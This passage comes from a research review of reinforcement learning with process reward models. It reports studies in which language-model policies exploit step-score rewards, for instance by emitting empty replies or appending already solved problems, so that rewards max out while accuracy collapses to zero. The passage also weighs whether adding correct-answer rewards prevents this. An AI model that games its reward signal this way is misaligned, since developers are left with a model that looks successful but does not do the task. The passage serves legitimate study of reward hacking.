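The use of very hard problems also limits the study. A policy that can solve only about one problem in 30 has almost no accuracy to lose, and may be unable to improve with any reward. A run that rewarded correct answers on the same problems would have shown whether improvement was possible.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports the same kind of collapse from a higher starting accuracy. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which started at about 53%, on the scores of three other PRMs, without answer labels. Two of the runs ended at 2.2% and 0.0%. The third, which used the PRM from PURE, rose to 55.2% at step 20 and fell to zero by about step 40. The failure is therefore not limited to the two PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues used in training, or to problems that are too hard for the policy.

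It also happens with larger policies. Rahman and colleagues used a policy with seven billion parameters in the experiments where policies appended an already solved problem, and PRM rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 steps. A model trained to judge only outcomes also collapsed, but not until about step 400. All of these runs used policies far smaller than the leading commercial models.

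Tiwari and colleagues also left out rewards for right answers, which developers often combine with step scores. An empty reply would miss out on such a reward, but that may not be enough to prevent exploitation. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the seven-billion-parameter policy exploited a PRM trained without step labels even when training also rewarded right answers on a tenth of the problems, though less severely than it exploited one trained with labels. The failed run by Singh and colleagues rewarded right answers on every problem and gave the step rewards a weight of 5. With a weight of 1 or less, accuracy stayed within three points of what rewarding right answers alone achieved, so the result of combining the two rewards depends heavily on the weight given to the step scores.
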